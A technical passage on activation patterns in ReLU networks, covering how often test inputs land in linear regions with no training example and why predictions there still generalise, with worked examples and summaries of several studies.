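They then trained hundreds of small fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, to find out what the ratio depends on. Width had a large effect. On MNIST, they used one hidden layer of 3 to 100 units, and the ratio fell from nearly 1 to almost 0 as the layer widened. It started near 1 because three units allow at most eight patterns for 60,000 images. On CIFAR-10, they used five hidden layers of 10 to 200 units each. Even the narrowest of these networks had a ratio of only about 0.1 on the training set, and the ratio fell to almost 0 as the layers widened.

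Longer training also lowered the ratio. He and colleagues report that it fell steadily over 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set) in MNIST networks with 40, 50 and 60 hidden units. They also report that it was almost zero before training, so it must have risen sharply early in training before falling. They explain the low initial value by saying that random weights already divide the input space finely enough to separate the images. A ratio near zero therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

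He and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 60,000 MNIST images, or between 10 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the same number of training steps each time. As the training set grew, the ratio fell towards zero on both the training and test sets. If the regions had stayed fixed, more examples could only have raised the expected ratio, because new examples would increasingly have landed in occupied regions. He and colleagues suggest that a larger training set makes the network divide the input space more finely, and that this outweighs the crowding from the extra examples.

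The ratio also depends on which units the pattern records. In networks with five layers of 40 units, the first layer alone separated nearly all the CIFAR-10 images, while later layers on their own had higher ratios. Recording more layers together lowered the ratio, since extra units can only split regions. Recording only the last layer is therefore likely to show more shared regions than recording the whole network. Other changes had smaller effects. Mislabelling 10% to 30% of the MNIST training images made the separation somewhat worse, and batch normalisation, gradient clipping and weight decay mattered less than width, training time and sample size.

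When He et al. fed uniformly random data to the narrow networks of 40 to 60 units that they had trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8. These networks had given nearly every digit image its own region, but they put most of the random inputs into shared ones. The number of regions in the whole input space is therefore a poor guide to how finely a network divides any particular kind of input.

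He and colleagues take this as evidence that training makes regions small near the data and leaves distant regions mostly unchanged. A simpler explanation may be that their random inputs were very close together. According to their main text, they drew these inputs from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, so any two are at most 2 apart. By comparison, an image with 100 white pixels is at least 10 from the origin. Inputs this close together would share regions in almost any narrow network. In the appendix, they instead describe drawing each pixel independently between 0 and 1, and this explanation wouldn't apply to such images.

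He and colleagues also compared the sizes of regions more directly, by picking a random direction and finding the longest line segment in that direction that fits inside a region. In a network with 50 hidden units, these segments were mostly shorter in regions containing digits than in those containing random inputs. This supports the first half of their explanation, that regions are smaller near the data, though part of the difference could have existed before training.

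### From the training set to the next input

The redundancy ratio describes the training examples. For a new input, the Good–Turing method estimates the chance of landing in an activation region that contains no training example. The estimate is the share of training examples that are the only one in their region.

Suppose we draw n + 1 inputs from the same source and the network is fixed. Each input is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last one is alone in its region equals the expected share of all n + 1 inputs that are alone in theirs. When n is large, the share among the first n is almost the same.

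The redundancy ratio r puts limits on this share. Suppose n examples occupy m regions, and s of those regions contain exactly one example. The other m − s regions contain at least two each, so

n ≥ s + 2(m − s), which gives s ≥ 2m − n.

Dividing by n, and using m/n = 1 − r, gives

s/n ≥ 2(1 − r) − 1 = 1 − 2r.

Since s cannot exceed m, the share is also at most 1 − r. If r = 1%, 60,000 examples occupy 59,400 regions, at least 58,800 examples are alone in their region, and the estimated chance that the next input falls in a new region is between 98% and 99%. For the random inputs above, where r is over 0.8, the estimated chance that another random input falls in a new region is below 20%.

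The estimate needs a large sample. In the small network, each of the four training examples is alone in its region, so the estimate is 100%. If the source draws both coordinates uniformly between −3 and 3, the three empty regions have areas of 9, 2 and 2 out of 36, so the true chance of landing in one is 13/36, or about 36%. Four examples are far too few, and these were also picked by hand.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes any of the n + 1 inputs could equally well have come last, even though the network's boundaries depend on the training examples and not on the new input. A larger sample does not fix this. For instance, training might push boundaries into the gaps between training examples and so separate them from one another more thoroughly than it separates fresh inputs. The share of training examples that are alone in their regions would then be misleading.

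One of the two cases where the assumption holds is an untrained network, whose random weights don't depend on the data. He et al. also found a ratio near zero in their untrained MNIST networks, so almost every new digit would land in a new region.

The other is the test set by itself, because training did not use it. Suppose 10,000 test images have a ratio of 1%. Then about 98% of fresh images would miss every region that those 10,000 occupy. A training set of 60,000 is six times as large and could occupy more regions, but we can bound the effect. If a region receives a share p of all inputs, the chance that N fresh inputs all miss it is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that 6N miss it is the sixth power of that. The average of a sixth power is never less than the sixth power of the average, so at least 0.98⁶, or about 89%, of fresh images would miss every region that 60,000 others occupy. This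 bound treats the 60,000 as fresh images rather than the ones the network was trained on, but it shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on how well training separates its own examples.

### Measuring the unseen share directly

A simple way to avoid the estimate is to store the activation patterns of the training examples and look up each test input's pattern. Joyce and Verschelde (2025) did this in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* because they were interested in speed. A network could store the local linear function of each occupied region and reuse it whenever a new input falls there. The time saved depends on the region coverage, which is how often new inputs fall in occupied regions.

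The experiments used MNIST, greyscale CIFAR-10, and SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. For each network size, 50 networks were trained for 5 epochs, and every unit was recorded. The table gives average region coverage, with average test accuracy in brackets.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (grey) | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 8 units | 99.7% (78.7%) | 91.3% (29.2%) | 96.0% (48.8%) |
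| 3 layers of 16 units | 93.5% (91.3%) | 24.4% (35.2%) | 48.1% (63.4%) |
| 3 layers of 32 units | 32.0% (93.9%) | 0.07% (39.0%) | 0.7% (71.6%) |

The share of test inputs that land in a region with a training example falls sharply as the network grows from 32 units to 96. On CIFAR-10, the 96-unit network placed only about 7 of the 10,000 test images in such a region. Networks for practical image recognition have many thousands of units, so the share should be practically zero when the activation pattern includes every unit. This agrees with Ji and colleagues' observation about unseen patterns in deep networks.

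Accuracy rises as coverage falls. The networks are not very good after only 5 epochs of training, but 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well above the 10% expected from guessing, and nearly all of those correct answers came from regions with no training example. On MNIST, the largest network was right about at least 91% of the uncovered images. Covered images make up 32.0% of the test set, and even if the network was right about all of them, its other correct answers make up 61.9% of the test set, out of the 68.0% that is uncovered.

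Coverage also depends on the data and the architecture. It was much higher for MNIST than for the photographs, and within MNIST it was high for the digits 1 and 9 but much lower for 2 and 3. Joyce and Verschelde also trained networks with skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. These networks had lower coverage in all nine comparisons, significantly in eight, and were at least as accurate. In the largest MNIST network, skip connections reduced coverage from 32.0% to 21.4%, while accuracy went from 93.9% to 94.4%.

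These results allow a rough check of the Good–Turing estimate. He and colleagues' narrowest CIFAR-10 networks had 50 units and a redundancy ratio of about 0.1, which implies that 80% to 90% of new inputs should have unseen patterns. In Joyce and Verschelde's networks with 48 units, 75.6% did. The networks differ in depth and training, and only one set of images was in colour, so the figures needn't match exactly, but the estimate is not wildly off. A better test would compare the estimated and measured shares for the same network.

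### How training moves the boundaries

Gradient descent moves a unit's boundary by changing the unit's weights and bias. An inactive unit keeps outputting zero after any small change in its weights, so a training example can move only the boundaries of units it activates.

A training step can move a test input from an unseen pattern to a seen one without any new data. In the small network, only the training example (1, 1) activates unit 3. Suppose its correct output is 0.5, the network gives 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then 1 for unit 3's bias and for each of its two weights. Updating unit 3 alone with a step size of 0.1 changes the bias from −1 to −1.1 and the weights from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9). This moves the unit's boundary from x₁ + x₂ = 1 to x₁ + x₂ = 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22. The pattern of a test input at (1.6, −0.5) therefore changes from (1,0,1), which is unseen,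 to (1,0,0), which the training example (0.5, −1) also has.

In very wide networks, each boundary may hardly need to move. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) study networks with one hidden layer where training changes only the biases. The gradient for each bias depends on an input only through its activation pattern. As long as the patterns stay the same, training amounts to an ordinary least-squares fit with the patterns' zeros and ones as features. They prove that the share of units that switch during training tends to zero as the network widens.

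This does not fully restore the Good–Turing argument for wide networks, because their regions can still depend on the training examples. One flipped unit is enough to change a pattern, and if 0.1% of 100,000 units switch, 100 units have flipped. Ordinary training also changes the weights, which can rotate a boundary as well as shift it.

The total number of regions changes little in training, but their arrangement can change a lot. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in two-dimensional slices through MNIST images and found that the number fell slightly at first and then recovered. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, found that different optimisation methods produce completely different regions at similar accuracy. Which test inputs have unseen patterns thus depends partly on the training method.

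Researchers disagree about whether training makes regions near the data smaller or larger. He et al. find that they get smaller. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, say in their abstract that boundaries "tend to move away from the training data points". They trained small networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 4, using images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels, and looked at a ball of radius 0.4 around each image. Their algorithm counts the units that might switch somewhere within the ball. If there are C such units, the ball can contain at most 2^C regions.

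The results in the body of the paper are less one-sided than the abstract. Over 20 epochs, the bound fell for the first several epochs and then rose, while the distance to the nearest boundary grew and then shrank. Balls around training images also tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points, which agrees with He and colleagues. The region figures are upper bounds rather than counts, except where C is zero, but the early fall in the bound fits with Hanin and Rolnick's slices and with the early jump that He and colleagues' redundancy ratios imply.

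Much later in training, the direction may reverse again. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) describes experiments by Humayun and colleagues (2024) in which the number of regions near the data dropped sharply in the final phase of training, after the network had fitted its training set. Özkan and Hirsch report that, in the same experiments, regions moved away from the data towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The drop coincided with better resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

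Patel and Montúfar offer a partial theory of this drop. They add a little random noise to the biases and measure how densely the boundaries then fall around typical inputs. They call this density the local complexity and show that it is approximately

Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) ].

The sum is over units that can affect the output at x. zᵢ(x) is unit i's total input before the bias is added, ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ is how steeply that total changes with x, and ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) is the probability density of the noisy bias at the value that puts the unit's boundary at x. The local complexity is high when many units are close to switching at typical inputs and their totals change steeply.

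Small weights provably force a low local complexity. In a network with L layers, local complexity is at most a constant times the L-th power of the smallest total weight size with which the network could compute the same function. Weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, should therefore lower this bound over a long training run. Early in training, when the weights of some networks stay close to their initial values, the local complexity of a shallow network also stays about the same.

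This makes a late drop plausible but does not prove it will happen. An upper limit can fall without the quantity it bounds falling, and one of Patel and Montúfar's stronger results holds only if training finds the best possible solution. They say that a detailed analysis of the training dynamics is an open problem. They observed a late drop in a network with four layers of 200 units trained on 1,000 MNIST images, but with initial weights twice the usual size. He et al. trained for up to 2,000 epochs and saw no late rise in the redundancy ratio. Either the late drop does not happen in every network, or it is too small to put many images into shared regions.

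Some of the disagreement may also come from averaging over different directions. Using breast cancer data, Özkan and Hirsch counted how many times units switch along straight lines between held-out examples. Training lowered the count between examples of the same class and raised it between examples of different classes, so an average over both kinds of line could rise or fall. Lines within a class matter more for region coverage, because an input is most likely to share a region with an example of its own class. Training may therefore raise coverage somewhat. In a large network this would make little difference, because two cat photographs that differ in 500 units before training and 250 after it would still have different patterns.

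The number of regions also depends on the training objective. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on unlabelled images, typically by learning to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared such networks with supervised ones of the same architecture by counting regions in a two-dimensional slice through three images from different classes. On MNIST, the supervised network had 12,817 regions after 100 epochs, while networks trained with the self-supervised methods SimCLR and SimSiam had 4,297 and 3,653. On FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits, the counts were 78,178, 8,080 and 10,731 respectively.

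On MNIST the classifier reached 88.0% accuracy, SimCLR 83.5% and SimSiam 79.2%, and two other self-supervised methods were below 70%, so Muthivhi and van Zyl overstate the similarity when they call the accuracy of the two groups comparable. The slice also runs between classes, where Özkan and Hirsch found that supervised training adds boundaries, so the gap in the number of regions could be smaller within a class. Nobody seems to have measured region coverage for self-supervised networks. Fewer regions should mean higher coverage, but that need not be an advantage. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that keeps SimSiam from giving every image the same output, only about 5% of the initial regions remained after 150 training steps. Such a network could have very high coverage and still be useless, because its outputs no longer distinguish between inputs.

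## Why predictions in an empty region are not arbitrary

A simple argument suggests that a network's answers in empty regions should be worthless:

1. No training example fell in the region.
2. Training therefore did not constrain the function that the network computes there.
3. A correct prediction in the region is therefore luck.

The conclusion is false. Joyce and Verschelde's largest MNIST network correctly classified at least 91% of the test images with unseen patterns, while guessing among ten digits would get about 10% right. The first statement is true by definition, so the argument must first go wrong at the second.

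Trimmel (2023), in *Network Parameterisation and Activation Functions in Deep Learning*, finds it unclear how information passes from the few regions with training examples to the vast majority without any. Part of the answer is that all regions use the same weights, and the functions of neighbouring regions must agree where they meet.

### How seen regions determine an unseen one

Training in one region can change the function in another, as the small network shows. The training step on (1, 1) described earlier changed both of unit 3's weights to 0.9 and its bias to −1.1. At the test input (2, −0.5), unit 3's total falls from 0.5 to 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.25, so the prediction rises from 1 to 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. The test input still has the pattern (1,0,1), which no training example has.

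For a network with one hidden layer, we can say exactly how the local linear functions depend on each other. Each active unit adds its own linear function to the output, whatever the other units do. In the original network, the patterns (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) differ only in unit 3, so subtracting one local function from the other leaves unit 3's contribution:

(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2.

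Adding this to the function for (1,0,0), which is x₁, switches unit 3 on there:

x₁ + (−2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) = −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2.

This is the function for the unseen pattern (1,0,1), and all three patterns used to derive it have training examples. We can derive the functions for the other two empty regions the same way. The function for (0,1,1) is that of (0,1,0) plus that of (1,1,1) minus that of (1,1,0), and the function for (0,0,0) is that of (1,0,0) plus that of (0,1,0) minus that of (1,1,0).

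In general, the seen local functions determine the function for an unseen pattern if that pattern lies in the affine hull of the seen patterns, as (1,0,1) does with weights of 1, 1 and −1. One hidden layer of M units can have up to 2^M patterns, but any M + 1 of them determine all the rest if none of the M + 1 lies in the affine hull of the others.

The rule also shows that the sceptic is right when a pattern includes an untrained unit, rather than just a new combination of trained ones. If (1, 1) were not in the training set, no training example would activate unit 3, and gradient descent would leave its weights at their random initial values. The prediction at (2, −0.5) would then depend on those random weights.

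Continuity gives the same function without using the weights. The region (1,0,1) borders (1,0,0) along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the output must equal x₁. It borders (1,1,1) along the line x₂ = 0, where the output must equal −x₁ + 2. The two borders meet at (1, 0), where the output is 1. Each step of (1, −1) along the first border raises the output by 1, and each step of (1, 0) along the second lowers it by 1. The test input is half a step in each direction from (1, 0), so its output is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.

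This second argument works at any depth, because every ReLU network is continuous. If we know the local functions on the other side of two of a region's boundaries, and the boundaries are not parallel, then continuity allows only one linear function in the region. In a large network, however, the neighbours of an empty region are nearly always empty too, so we would have to infer its function through a long chain of empty regions.

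### What the training examples leave open

Both derivations start from the local functions of seen regions, but a training set doesn't contain functions. It contains correct outputs at individual points. A linear function of two inputs has three coefficients, and each seen region of the small network has only one training example. Many other networks therefore fit the same four examples exactly. Some of them differ from the original only in the term for unit 3:

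| Term for unit 3 | Pattern of (2, −0.5) | Output at (2, −0.5) | Output at (1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1,0,1) | 1 | −0.5 |
| −2.5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.2) | (1,0,1) | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| −2·ReLU(2x₁ − 1) | (1,0,1) | −4 | −1.5 |
| −2·ReLU(2x₂ − 1) | (1,0,0) | 2 | 0.5 |

Training constrains the function in the empty region but does not fully determine it. Gradient descent can find different networks that fit the training data, depending on the initial weights and the details of training.

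In the last column, the input (1.5, 1) has the pattern (1,1,1) in all four networks, and a training example shares that pattern, yet the outputs still disagree. One example fixes the output at one point of its region but leaves the slope undetermined. With 784 pixels, a local linear function has 785 coefficients for each output, so determining it from its own region alone would take at least 785 examples. In large networks, however, most occupied regions hold a single example. This is a problem for the sceptic, because if a reliable prediction required enough examples in the input's own region, predictions in seen regions would be luck as well. A network's reliability between training examples must therefore come from something that works across regions.

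A prediction can be completely determined by the weights and still be wrong. Suppose two tasks have correct outputs that match the small network in every seen region, but at (2, −0.5) the correct output is 1 in one task and 7 in the other. Both tasks give the same training set and therefore the same trained network, whose prediction of 1 is right for the first task and wrong for the second. Inspecting the weights therefore cannot reveal which task the network was trained on. Shared weights can at most extend a regularity from seen regions to unseen ones, and the prediction is right only if the task has the same regularity there.

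### What changes with depth

In a deep network, a unit's effect on the output depends on which units in later layers are active. In the enlarged example, unit 4 computes ReLU(f(x₁, x₂) − 0.5). If unit 4's output is the network's output, unit 3 affects it only when unit 4 is active.

Suppose we start from the pattern (1,0,0,0), where the output is zero. Switching on unit 3 alone adds nothing, and switching on unit 4 alone gives x₁ − 0.5. Adding the two effects predicts x₁ − 0.5 for the pattern (1,0,1,1), or 1.5 at the test input (2, −0.5). The correct function is −x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.5, which gives 0.5. The adding rule fails because the two units are in different layers. It still holds for units in the same layer as long as the patterns of all other layers stay the same. With unit 4 active throughout, the functions for (1,0,0), (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) give

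(x₁ − 0.5) + (−x₁ − x₂ + 1.5) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = −x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.5,

as they should.

A path is a route from an input to the output that passes through one unit in each hidden layer, and it is active if all its units are. Each active path multiplies its input by the product of the weights along the way, and the slope of the local linear function is the sum of these products. A deep network has far more paths than weights, so the paths must share weights.

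Shared weights can determine the combined effect of two units that were never active together. Suppose a network has one input, units a and b in its first hidden layer, a single unit m in its second, and units c and d in its third, so every path runs through m. In training, a was active with c and with d, while b was active with c but never with d. The path through b and d has the same weights up to m as the path through b and c, and the same weights after m as the path through a and d. If the weights multiply to 6 along the path through a and c, 3 through a and d, and 4 through b and c, then the product through b and d must be 3 × 4 / 6 = 2.

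If b connected directly to d, without unit m in between, the connection would have its own weight. The gradient for that weight is zero whenever either unit is inactive, so if no training example activates both, the weight keeps its random initial value (or shrinks towards zero under weight decay), even though both units may be well trained in other combinations. The second step of the sceptical argument is true of that weight, though in a wide layer it would be one of many that affect the prediction. Adding a second unit to the middle layer would also break the rule, because each effect would then be a sum of two products, and three effects would no longer determine the fourth.

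Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) look for such conditions systematically in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*. They point out that a network's linear pieces depend on each other because they share one set of parameters, and that these dependencies affect how the network generalises outside its training set. For a fixed combination of activation patterns, the outputs are polynomials in the weights. Eliminating the weights from these polynomials gives equations that the outputs must satisfy however the network was trained.

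Many of these equations limit the rank of a matrix. One of their examples has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, without biases, so the local linear function for each pattern is a 2 × 2 matrix. With only one unit active, the matrix has rank at most one, and the matrix for (1,1) is the sum of those for (1,0) and (0,1). Suppose the matrix for (1,1) is the identity, and the matrix for (1,0) has entries a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The matrix for (1,0) has rank at most one, so ad = bc. The matrix for (0,1) is the identity minus the matrix for (1,0). Its rank is also at most one, which together with ad = bc gives a + d = 1. These two equations in four unknowns rule out most matrices but still allow infinitely many.

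Alexandr and Montúfar find conditions of this kind for two patterns, on differences and combinations of the two matrices, in both shallow and deep networks. They conjecture that there are no others for shallow networks, but fully characterising the dependencies remains an open problem. The equations hold for every choice of weights, including random ones, so they describe what an architecture can do but do not show whether a trained network's predictions are right.

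Another way to describe the link between two inputs is to count the active paths they share. The neural path kernel, which Lakshminarayanan and Singh proposed in 2020, multiplies the number of shared active paths from any one input coordinate by the inner product of the two inputs. If the patterns stayed fixed and training could adjust the product of weights on each path separately, a gradient step on a training example would change the output at a test input in proportion to the kernel's value for that pair. Real training adjusts individual weights, each of which belongs to many paths, so the proportionality is only a guide.

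In the three-unit network, we can treat the biases as weights on a third input that always equals 1. The test input (2, −0.5) then has an inner product of 2.5 with both (1, 1) and (0.5, −1). It shares two active units with (1, 1) and one with (0.5, −1), so the kernel is 5 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The Hamming distance is 1 for both because it also counts units that are inactive for both inputs as agreement. The kernel is 1.45 for (0.3, 0.3). It is zero for (−1, 0.5), which shares no active unit with the test input, so a training step on that example doesn't change the prediction.

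Depth makes this measure much stricter. In a fully connected network, the number of shared paths is the product of the numbers of shared active units in each layer. Two inputs that share 90% of their active units in each of ten layers share 35% of their active paths, and two that share half in each layer share about 0.1%. The prediction for a test input may therefore depend mostly on the few training examples whose patterns agree with its own in every layer.

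### What the patterns reveal about the class

If unseen patterns were arbitrary combinations, they would carry little information about the correct answer. He and colleagues tested this by giving simple classifiers only the patterns. These classifiers included K-nearest neighbours, which assigns a test pattern to the most common class among the closest training patterns, and an adapted version of K-means, a method that sorts patterns into clusters.

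On MNIST, with the five convolutional networks described earlier, nearest neighbours classified between 98.59% and 99.49% of the test images correctly. It almost always used patterns that were close to the test pattern but not equal to it. K-means did about as well for four of the networks, with 98.31% to 99.95%, but reached only 69.87% for DenseNet-28, compared with 98.59% for nearest neighbours. Perhaps the patterns of a single digit form several separate groups in that network. This would hurt k-means, which looks for a few large clusters, much more than nearest neighbours, which uses only the closest patterns.

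MNIST is an easy test, since images of the same digit are often similar even as raw pixels. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours on the patterns classified only about half of the images correctly, similar to the accuracy of the networks themselves. This suggests that the patterns reflect what the network predicts at least as much as what is in the image. When a network misclassifies a cat as a dog, the cat's pattern may well be closest to those of dogs. Closeness to seen patterns therefore explains why the predictions are consistent, but their accuracy depends on how well the network has grouped the patterns by class.

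### Replacing the functions of empty regions

A more direct test is to replace the local linear function of each test image with one built from the training images. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (2023). They computed the local linear function at each of the 60,000 training images and clustered these functions with K-means, separately for each of the ten outputs. For each test image, they replaced the network's local function for each output with the nearest cluster centre and chose the class with the highest output. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

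| Clusters per output | One hidden layer, 128 units | Small convolutional network | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| 10,000 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |

The network with one hidden layer is close to linear, since a single averaged function per output gets 86.8%. Inception-v3 is at chance with one function but gets 96.6% with ten. Its tens of thousands of occupied regions thus seem to contain variations on a small number of functions, and an average over training regions approximates the exact function in an empty region fairly well.

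Sattelberg and colleagues conclude that all the networks except ResNet-152 keep much of their accuracy with ten clusters, but the losses look larger when expressed as error counts. Inception-v3 goes from 92 errors in 10,000 to 340, and ResNet-152 goes from 108 to 1,834. Even with 10,000 clusters, which contain an average of six training images each, ResNet-152 makes 619 errors. Much of what it gets right must depend on how its local function differs between similar regions.

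The procedure also has an advantage because it chooses the cluster using the network's own function at the test image, which is known only after the network has processed that image. The experiment shows that an approximate function can often replace the exact one, but not that the training regions alone would have been enough to find it.

In a second experiment from the same paper, Sattelberg and colleagues compared pairs of networks. For each pair, they fitted a linear map from one network's local functions at the training images to the other's, then applied it to the first network's local functions at the test images. The mapped functions classified between 88.7% and 98.4% of the test images correctly, depending on the pair. A map fitted on regions with training images therefore also worked on regions that nearly all lacked them, which would be hard to explain if the functions there were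 arbitrary.

### Keeping only what the training examples use

*TropEx* (Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021) builds a replacement that does not use the network's function at the test image. Any ReLU network can be written as a difference of two maxima, each taken over a list of linear functions. The TropEx algorithm keeps only the linear functions that matter at the training examples. In an abstract for RISE's *Learning Machines Seminars*, Trimmel describes the result as a function that agrees with the network around every training point but has far fewer linear regions.

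The same idea can be carried out by hand for the three-unit network, which equals

max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2).

At the four training examples, the largest term in the first maximum is x₁ + x₂ twice, x₁ once and x₂ once, but never 0. Both terms of the second maximum occur. Keeping only the terms that occur gives

max(x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2).

At (2, −0.5) the reduced function gives 2 − 1 = 1, which matches the network's output because the empty region pairs a term from one training example with a term from another. The reduced function also agrees with the network throughout the empty region (0,1,1). It differs from the network in the third empty region. At (−1, −1) the network outputs 0 but the reduced function gives −1, because it lacks the term that is largest there.

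For trained networks, Trimmel reports that the extracted function's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images fell a lot with convolutional networks but was much more stable with fully connected ones. This was true even for two networks with the same number of units after each layer. The terms used at the training examples thus account for much of how a fully connected network generalises, while a convolutional network seems to rely more on terms not used at any training example. Those terms still come from trained weights, so the drop in accuracy does not mean that they are arbitrary.

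Trimmel also compared the coefficients of different regions and found that the distances and angles between them were not close to zero. His conclusion that similar activation patterns cannot explain generalisation is too strong. The finding rules out that every region has nearly the same function, but patterns can be close while the functions differ. In the small network, flipping unit 3 changes the slope from (1, 0) in region (1,0,0) to (−1, −2), an angle of about 117 degrees, yet three seen regions completely determine the second function. An unseen region's function can therefore be a recombination of functions from seen regions, as well as resemble one of them. Classification also doesn't require an accurate function, since only the order of the outputs matters.

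### Similarity between neighbours, and random labels

Resemblance between neighbouring regions still matters, because if a network's function changes little from one region to the next, its predictions in empty regions are less likely to be surprising. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, measured the total effect of such changes. They take a straight path between two inputs, draw a straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends, and calculate the area between this line and the actual output along the path. They call this area the absolute deviation.

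In the small network, the path from (1, −0.5) to (2, −0.5) crosses one boundary. The output rises from 1 to 1.5 and falls back to 1, so the absolute deviation is the area of a triangle with base 1 and height 0.5, which is 0.25. If unit 3 had an output weight of −0.2 instead of −2, the path would cross the same boundary and the same number of regions, but the deviation would be only 0.025.

The experiments used an eight-layer VGG network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with some runs on CIFAR-100. Each of 1,024 closed paths started from a training image and ran through eight copies of it, shifted around a circle with a radius of four pixels. To vary the difficulty of the task, Gamba and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels with noise and trained each network until it fitted all its training labels.

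Networks trained on noisy labels had a higher absolute deviation than those trained on clean labels on at least 99% of the paths at every noise level, and the deviation was highest when all the labels were noise. The number of regions did not differ in a consistent direction, since with noisy labels ResNet-18 had more regions on most paths and the VGG network had fewer on practically all of them.

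Random labels also help separate two questions conflated in the sceptical argument: whether training examples constrain predictions in empty regions, and whether those predictions are accurate. Like any other network, one trained on random labels shares its weights between regions and is continuous across boundaries, so its training examples still constrain its predictions in empty regions. But no rule carries over from random labels to new images, so the network can do no better than guess. The third step of the argument is then true even though the second is still false. With ordinary labels, similar images mostly belong to the same class, so a network can fit its training set with a function that changes little around each image, which also helps it classify new images.

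Network size also matters. Gamba and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 with base widths from very small up to the standard 64, replacing 20% of the labels with noise. As width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak at width 16, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Width 16 was where the networks first fitted the whole training set, including the noisy labels. The absolute deviation was low for the narrowest networks, also peaked at width 16, and then fell along with the test error, while the number of regions increased across the whole range of widths.

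The widest networks therefore had the most regions, and presumably the largest share of empty ones, but made fewer errors than those at the peak. Gamba and colleagues interpret this as neighbouring regions becoming more similar. This is plausible, but they inferred the similarity without comparing the local functions directly, and a function that zigzags steeply across very small regions would also stay close to a straight line. Their paths also run around training images, so the link to errors on test images is a correlation across networks. Researchers would need to compare individual test inputs to show that a prediction is more likely to be right where the neighbouring functions are more alike.

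## Bounding the error of a region with no training example

Training examples constrain a network's predictions in empty regions, but much more tightly in some than in others. An upper limit on the error in a given region would help us decide whether to trust a prediction there. Such limits are easy to derive for regions with many training examples. For an empty region, we have to use evidence from elsewhere, and the limit depends heavily on how we weight that evidence.

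### One region on its own

Give each example an error r between 0 and 1, for instance 0 if the network classifies it correctly and 1 if not. Suppose region i contains Nᵢ training examples, and their average error is R̂ᵢ. The region's true error Rᵢ is the expected error on a new input from that region. If the examples are independent and the network was fixed before anyone drew them, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, gives

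Rᵢ ≤ R̂ᵢ + √(log(2/δ) / 2Nᵢ)

with probability above 1 − δ. Here log is the natural logarithm, and δ is the chance of failure we are willing to accept.

At δ = 0.05, the square root falls to 0.1 only with 185 examples. With one example it is above 1, so the bound doesn't limit the error, and with no examples it is infinite. In a large network nearly every occupied region holds a single example, so the bound is useless for those regions too.

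*Predicting Unreliable Predictions by Shattering a Neural Network* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) also criticises the bound for treating each region as unrelated to the others. Regions share boundaries and weights, so examples outside a region are also evidence about it. The paper proposes a bound that uses this evidence and stays finite for empty regions. A revised version appeared in 2022 as *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*.

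### Counting examples with similar patterns

The new bound starts from a weighting function k(g, h), which is never negative and says how much an example in region g should count as evidence about region h. Write hₙ for the region of training example n. The training density of h is the weighted count

w(h) = k(h, h₁) + k(h, h₂) + … + k(h, h_N).

Dividing w(h) by its total over all regions gives P(h) = w(h) / Σ w(g), so the values sum to 1. Ji and colleagues treat P(h) as a probability, but it measures only how many training examples have similar patterns, not the chance that a new input lands in the region.

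For the three-unit network, we use k = exp(−H²/2), where H is the Hamming distance between two patterns. An example has weight 1 at distance 0, about 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. The test input (2, −0.5) has the unseen pattern (1,0,1), which is at distances 1, 1, 2 and 3 from the four training patterns, so its density is 0.607 + 0.607 + 0.135 + 0.011 = 1.36.

| Pattern | Distances to the training patterns | w(h) | P(h) |
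|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0), seen | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2.82 | 0.225 |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1), seen | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1.88 | 0.150 |
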